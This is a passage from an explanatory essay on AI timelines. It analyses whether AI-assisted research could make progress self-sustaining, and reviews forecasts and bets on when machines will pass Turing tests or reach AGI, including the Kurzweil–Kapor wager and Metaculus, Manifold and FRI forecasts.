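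Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such help could make progress accelerate without any further growth in researchers or computing power, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Better AI speeds up research, which produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their estimates, progress becomes self-sustaining if:

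return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

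To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They compared this with early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped at all. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in the meantime, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

At that rate, the 7 points gained from tripling algorithmic efficiency multiply research effort by only about 1.8. Effort would have to triple again to keep up the pace, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and computers.

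The true figure may be lower than 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. (METR tests the capabilities of AI systems, and the paper's lead author works there.) But the effect of each point is probably growing, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent rise. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

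If acceleration became self-sustaining, the formula for a growing rate would overestimate the waits, because g would keep rising. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such acceleration is unlikely to last, since adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit. If a training process has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI improves only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other part too.

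A forecast based on breakthroughs depends most on whether AI helps people find new ideas or only helps them develop the ones they have. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be much better at improving benchmark scores than at making major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new surroundings. They also mention contrary evidence. When Anthropic compared decisions in its own research, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An AI that was only trying to raise a score might also come across a method for continual learning, one of the breakthroughs Hassabis thinks may be missing.

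A forecast can change depending on whether AI speeds up the search for ideas or only the development that follows. Suppose two breakthroughs are missing, the median wait until both are made is 10 years, and development then takes five more. If AI halves only the development time, the total falls from 15 years to 12.5. If it also halves the wait for the breakthroughs, the total falls to 7.5.

The present evidence is much stronger for faster development. It doesn't show that research generations have become shorter, because transformers have remained dominant since soon after 2017, even as companies have kept releasing new models. AI may also help less with tests that go beyond conversation. It can write a robot's software and analyse brain recordings, but people still have to build the robot and record from living brains, and faster coding doesn't speed up either step much.

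## What dates do forecasters give, and how have earlier dates turned out?

Forecasters tend to expect a machine to pass a long text-based Turing test with demanding judges by about 2029. Their dates for AGI range from 2027 to 2050, largely because they define it differently. None of these forecasts is for passing a test that covers most human behaviour. Earlier forecasts have been both too early and too late. Machines passed for human in text later than Turing predicted, but they have recently improved at mathematics and programming faster than most experts expected.

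### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil, in a wager run by the Long Now Foundation, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and if Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*).

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member chooses three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three people for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All of the candidates may invent their life stories. The judges then label each candidate human or machine, and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

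- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The ranking condition is hard to meet even for a perfect imitator. If nobody can tell the computer from the people, each judge is in effect ranking the four at random. The computer then has to do at least as well as two of three equally convincing people, and its chance of managing this in one trial is 9/16, or about 56%. (If the judges label only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine, a computer that meets the ranking condition always meets the other one too.)

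Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't include a method for combining their results. In three independent trials, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least once, a 59% chance of passing at least twice, and an 18% chance of passing every time. The committee's choice of method could therefore matter as much as the quality of the machine.

Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet in October 2025. Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, were less confident. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and two other markets on the bet stood at 52% and 55% in November, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing*. The 60% market pays those who bet on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner,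 so its traders also had to consider whether the test would go smoothly.

Some traders have argued that Kurzweil will lose on a technicality, because no company would train a model to lie as much as the test requires. Jones and Bergen's results weaken this argument, since a short prompt got GPT-4.5 to play a human character. But the results don't show that a model could keep this up for two hours with judges chosen by a committee that includes Kapor's representative.

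### A test with expert judges

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a test with tougher judges than the bet requires. The conversation must last at least two hours. Every judge and human player must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails, and must try to make the machine lose.

The pass mark is much more lenient, however, so a machine could pass this test and fail Kurzweil's, or the reverse. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human players. With five human players, the machine passes if half of the judges name one of the people as their best guess for the machine. Judges who guessed at random would name the real machine one time in six, so the experts could do three times as well as chance and the machine would still pass.

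In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would pass a long Turing test with expert judges was 4 December 2028, with quartiles in May 2026 and August 2033. By October 2025 the median had moved to 10 May 2029. By then GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute test with untrained judges, so forecasters apparently didn't take that as a reason to expect a pass on the long test much sooner. The October figure is now a year old. Metaculus' median date for general AI has since moved more than two years earlier, and the date for this test may have moved too.

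Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, set a still harder standard in January 2023, requiring the machine to pass an adversarial test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts on various subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), cites Samotsvety's probabilities as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts the median between 2030 and 2050. The forecast predates GPT-4's release, so it's a poor guide to what the group would say now.

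### Why Manifold's date jumps around

Manifold also has a market on the year in which an AI can pass a "high quality" adversarial test. Its criteria are still a draft and refer traders to the Metaculus question and the Kurzweil bet. Manifold's *AGI When?* gave 2031 as the expected year in April 2025, 2034 a month later, and 2036 or 2038 in March 2026, depending on the archived copy. In May 2026 Manifold showed 2046.

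This is partly because these are averages, so they depend heavily on the market's last option, 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later". One trader noticed that the page gave 2031 as the expected year even though the years up to 2029 had a combined probability of 62%.

Averaging can't explain the 2046 figure. If no date is later than 2049, an average of 2046 means the chance of a pass by 2034 is at most 20%. That would be a drastic change of opinion in two months, and Metaculus' forecasts show no similar change. A temporary distortion in a play-money market seems more likely, so 2046 shouldn't count as a serious forecast.

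### What sets the date for "general AI"?

Metaculus' general AI question combines a two-hour test using text, images and sound with the model car and two written examinations. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032, and by late October it was 8 November 2030. Anyone claiming a pass may not have to run all the tests, since a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts, is also enough under the criteria on Manifold's copy of the question.

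Assembling the model car is probably the requirement that determines the date. In October 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, about four years after the median for the expert-judged Turing test. The written examinations are unlikely to explain the gap, because LLMs already did well on questions of both kinds. Images and sound may explain some of it, but recorded voice messages are easier to fake than live speech, and GPT-4o's descriptions of pictures were already hard to tell from people's. The remaining requirement is assembling the car, and machines are furthest behind in robotics.

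Different people answered the two questions, which weakens this reasoning. About 1,800 forecasters had answered the general AI question and only 175 the Turing test question. Forecasts can differ greatly between groups. In FRI's 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted when one system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. Metaculus' median at the time was 2040, even though its test included the robot and FRI's did not.

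Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general AI", which doesn't require a robot. The AI must pass a text-only Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for conversation programs. The other requirements include the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of these, because it's the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. So the Turing test will probably be the last requirement that AI meets for weakly general AI, and the robot will be the last for general AI.

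The two dates have recently moved closer together. In June 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI, more than four and a half years apart. By late October the gap was just over three years. Forecasters may expect better AI to speed up robotics, but we can't tell their reasons from the medians alone.

### Forecasts of AGI and automation

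The better-known forecasts have other targets. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from June 2026. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029, and in August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich simply predicts "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*.

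| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey | 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
| FRI's expert panel | June 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
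| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |

Lee gives FRI's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition that people who quote the date usually leave out. The panel's median probability of such agreement was 80%. If half of that probability lies before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until later.

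The AI Impacts result depends heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116, almost seventy years later than the median for every task. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so most of the difference must come from how respondents think about tasks and jobs.

These forecasts all concern what a machine can do, not whether it seems human, so none of them gives a date for passing a broad Turing test. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a definition under which respondents ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. A Turing test consists largely of such parts. FRI's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it without a body. An Automated Coder only has to write software,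 so it could qualify even if it answered every question in the style of a manual. AGI in these senses, as in Hassabis's, could arrive before or after a machine that passes for a person.

None of these forecasters gives a date for the embodied Turing test or the NeuroAI Turing test. Before asking for one, a forecasting platform would have to settle details that the proposals leave open, such as which animal the machine should imitate and for how long, or which brain area and distance measure to use. A narrow question, such as one about a simulated mouse in a standard set of tasks, would be easy enough to write, but its answer would be of little use in predicting when AI will pass a test of human behaviour.

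### Turing was late by 14 or 25 years

Turing expected machines to fool judges 30% of the time by about 2000, but the best program still fell short of that in 2009. In 2014, contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had fooled a third of its judges. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, didn't claim to have won his bet, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

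Turing's date was about 14 years too early if Goostman counts as a success. Otherwise, it was about 25 years too early, since the clearest success came in 2025, when GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona.

The choice of judges also affects this comparison. In Jones and Bergen's study, online workers took the 1960s program ELIZA for the human in 27% of games, three points below Turing's 30% mark. With slightly more gullible judges, ELIZA might have met his prediction decades early. The mark is so low that the date of a pass depends as much on the judges as on the program.

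Turing's storage estimate of a billion bits was further off than his date. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which won 38% of its games without a persona, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, roughly 6,500 times his estimate. A much smaller system might also do it, but nobody has shown that a billion bits is enough.

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected AI to pass a Turing test by the end of the 2020s because exponential improvements in brain-scanning tools and databases would let engineers reproduce human intelligence from the brain. The systems that have come closest learned from text instead, so if one of them passes in time for him to win his bet, that won't be evidence for his theory of how it would happen.

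### Always two years away

Metaculus has a longer record than most forecasters, because its users have answered the same two questions since 2020. The table gives their median forecasts at various times. Those times are approximate, since most come from archived copies of the site.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
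| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The largest change came in 2022 and early 2023, as language models improved quickly. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that both dates had moved about 25 years earlier, since early 2020 for weakly general AI and within a single year for general AI. January 2026 passed without an announcement that settled the question.

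That isn't strong evidence against the forecasters, because even a good forecaster should see about half of their median dates pass without the event. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI is more striking. It was almost exactly two years away in December 2024 (11 December 2026), again in October 2025, and again in June 2026. A date can keep receding without the forecasts being mistaken. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, the median wait stays the same until it happens. With a two-year median wait, there was about a 59% chance that weakly general AI wouldn't arrive in the 18 months from December 2024.

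It's also unclear whether the forecasters misjudged what AI could do or how soon someone would test it. GPT-4.5 passed a short three-party test ten months before January 2026, but Metaculus requires a single system that meets every condition, and someone has to show that it does. Companies gain little by entering a model in such a text contest. In October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters were in effect giving a 25% chance that a system good enough to qualify had already been announced.

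The forecast date for general AI has changed surprisingly little since 2023. Every forecast in the table from then on falls between 2030 and 2033, and the latest median is only about a year earlier than the 2023 median. Forecasters who gave October 2031 could still be about right, but a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate.

### Poggio's secretary

Poggio doubted that a machine could pass for a smart secretary within 15 or 20 years if it had to perceive emotions. His forecast is harder to score. The interview in OpenGov Asia has no date, but he mentions a recent article in which Hassabis argued that neuroscience would provide AI's next breakthroughs. That suggests the interview is from about 2017, so his period would end between 2032 and 2037.

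Poggio's doubt could still prove justified. An AI system can already write letters and arrange meetings. People might well take it for a human assistant in a short exchange of messages, but they would probably recognise it as an AI on the telephone. He also made the emotional part a condition without saying how to test it. He could have meant that the system must correctly name a caller's mood, or that it must respond as a tactful person would, and any argument in 2035 about whether he was right will mostly be about which he meant.

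### Recent forecasts have been too slow

Forecasts of AI's measurable skills have instead tended to underestimate progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd belongs to FRI's panel and includes his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

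Long-range forecasts in mathematics did even worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof, and that could take years.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. He thinks *AI 2027* is among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario.

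These results are a good reason to suspect that FRI's date of 2050 is too late, because its panel includes the groups that underestimated progress. They are a weaker reason to expect AI to pass a broad Turing test sooner. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train models on millions of attempts without involving people. Only people can judge whether a handshake or a pause in conversation seems human, and AI has advanced much less in those areas.

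Forecasters may also find it easier to predict when a machine will have a skill than when someone will test it. Companies publish a FrontierMath score within days of releasing a model, but a two-hour Turing test with expert judges needs an organiser, a budget and people willing to spend whole days chatting. A machine could therefore be good enough to pass for some time before anyone finds out. The Kurzweil bet has less of this problem than the other forecasts because its rules provide for a final session in 2029.
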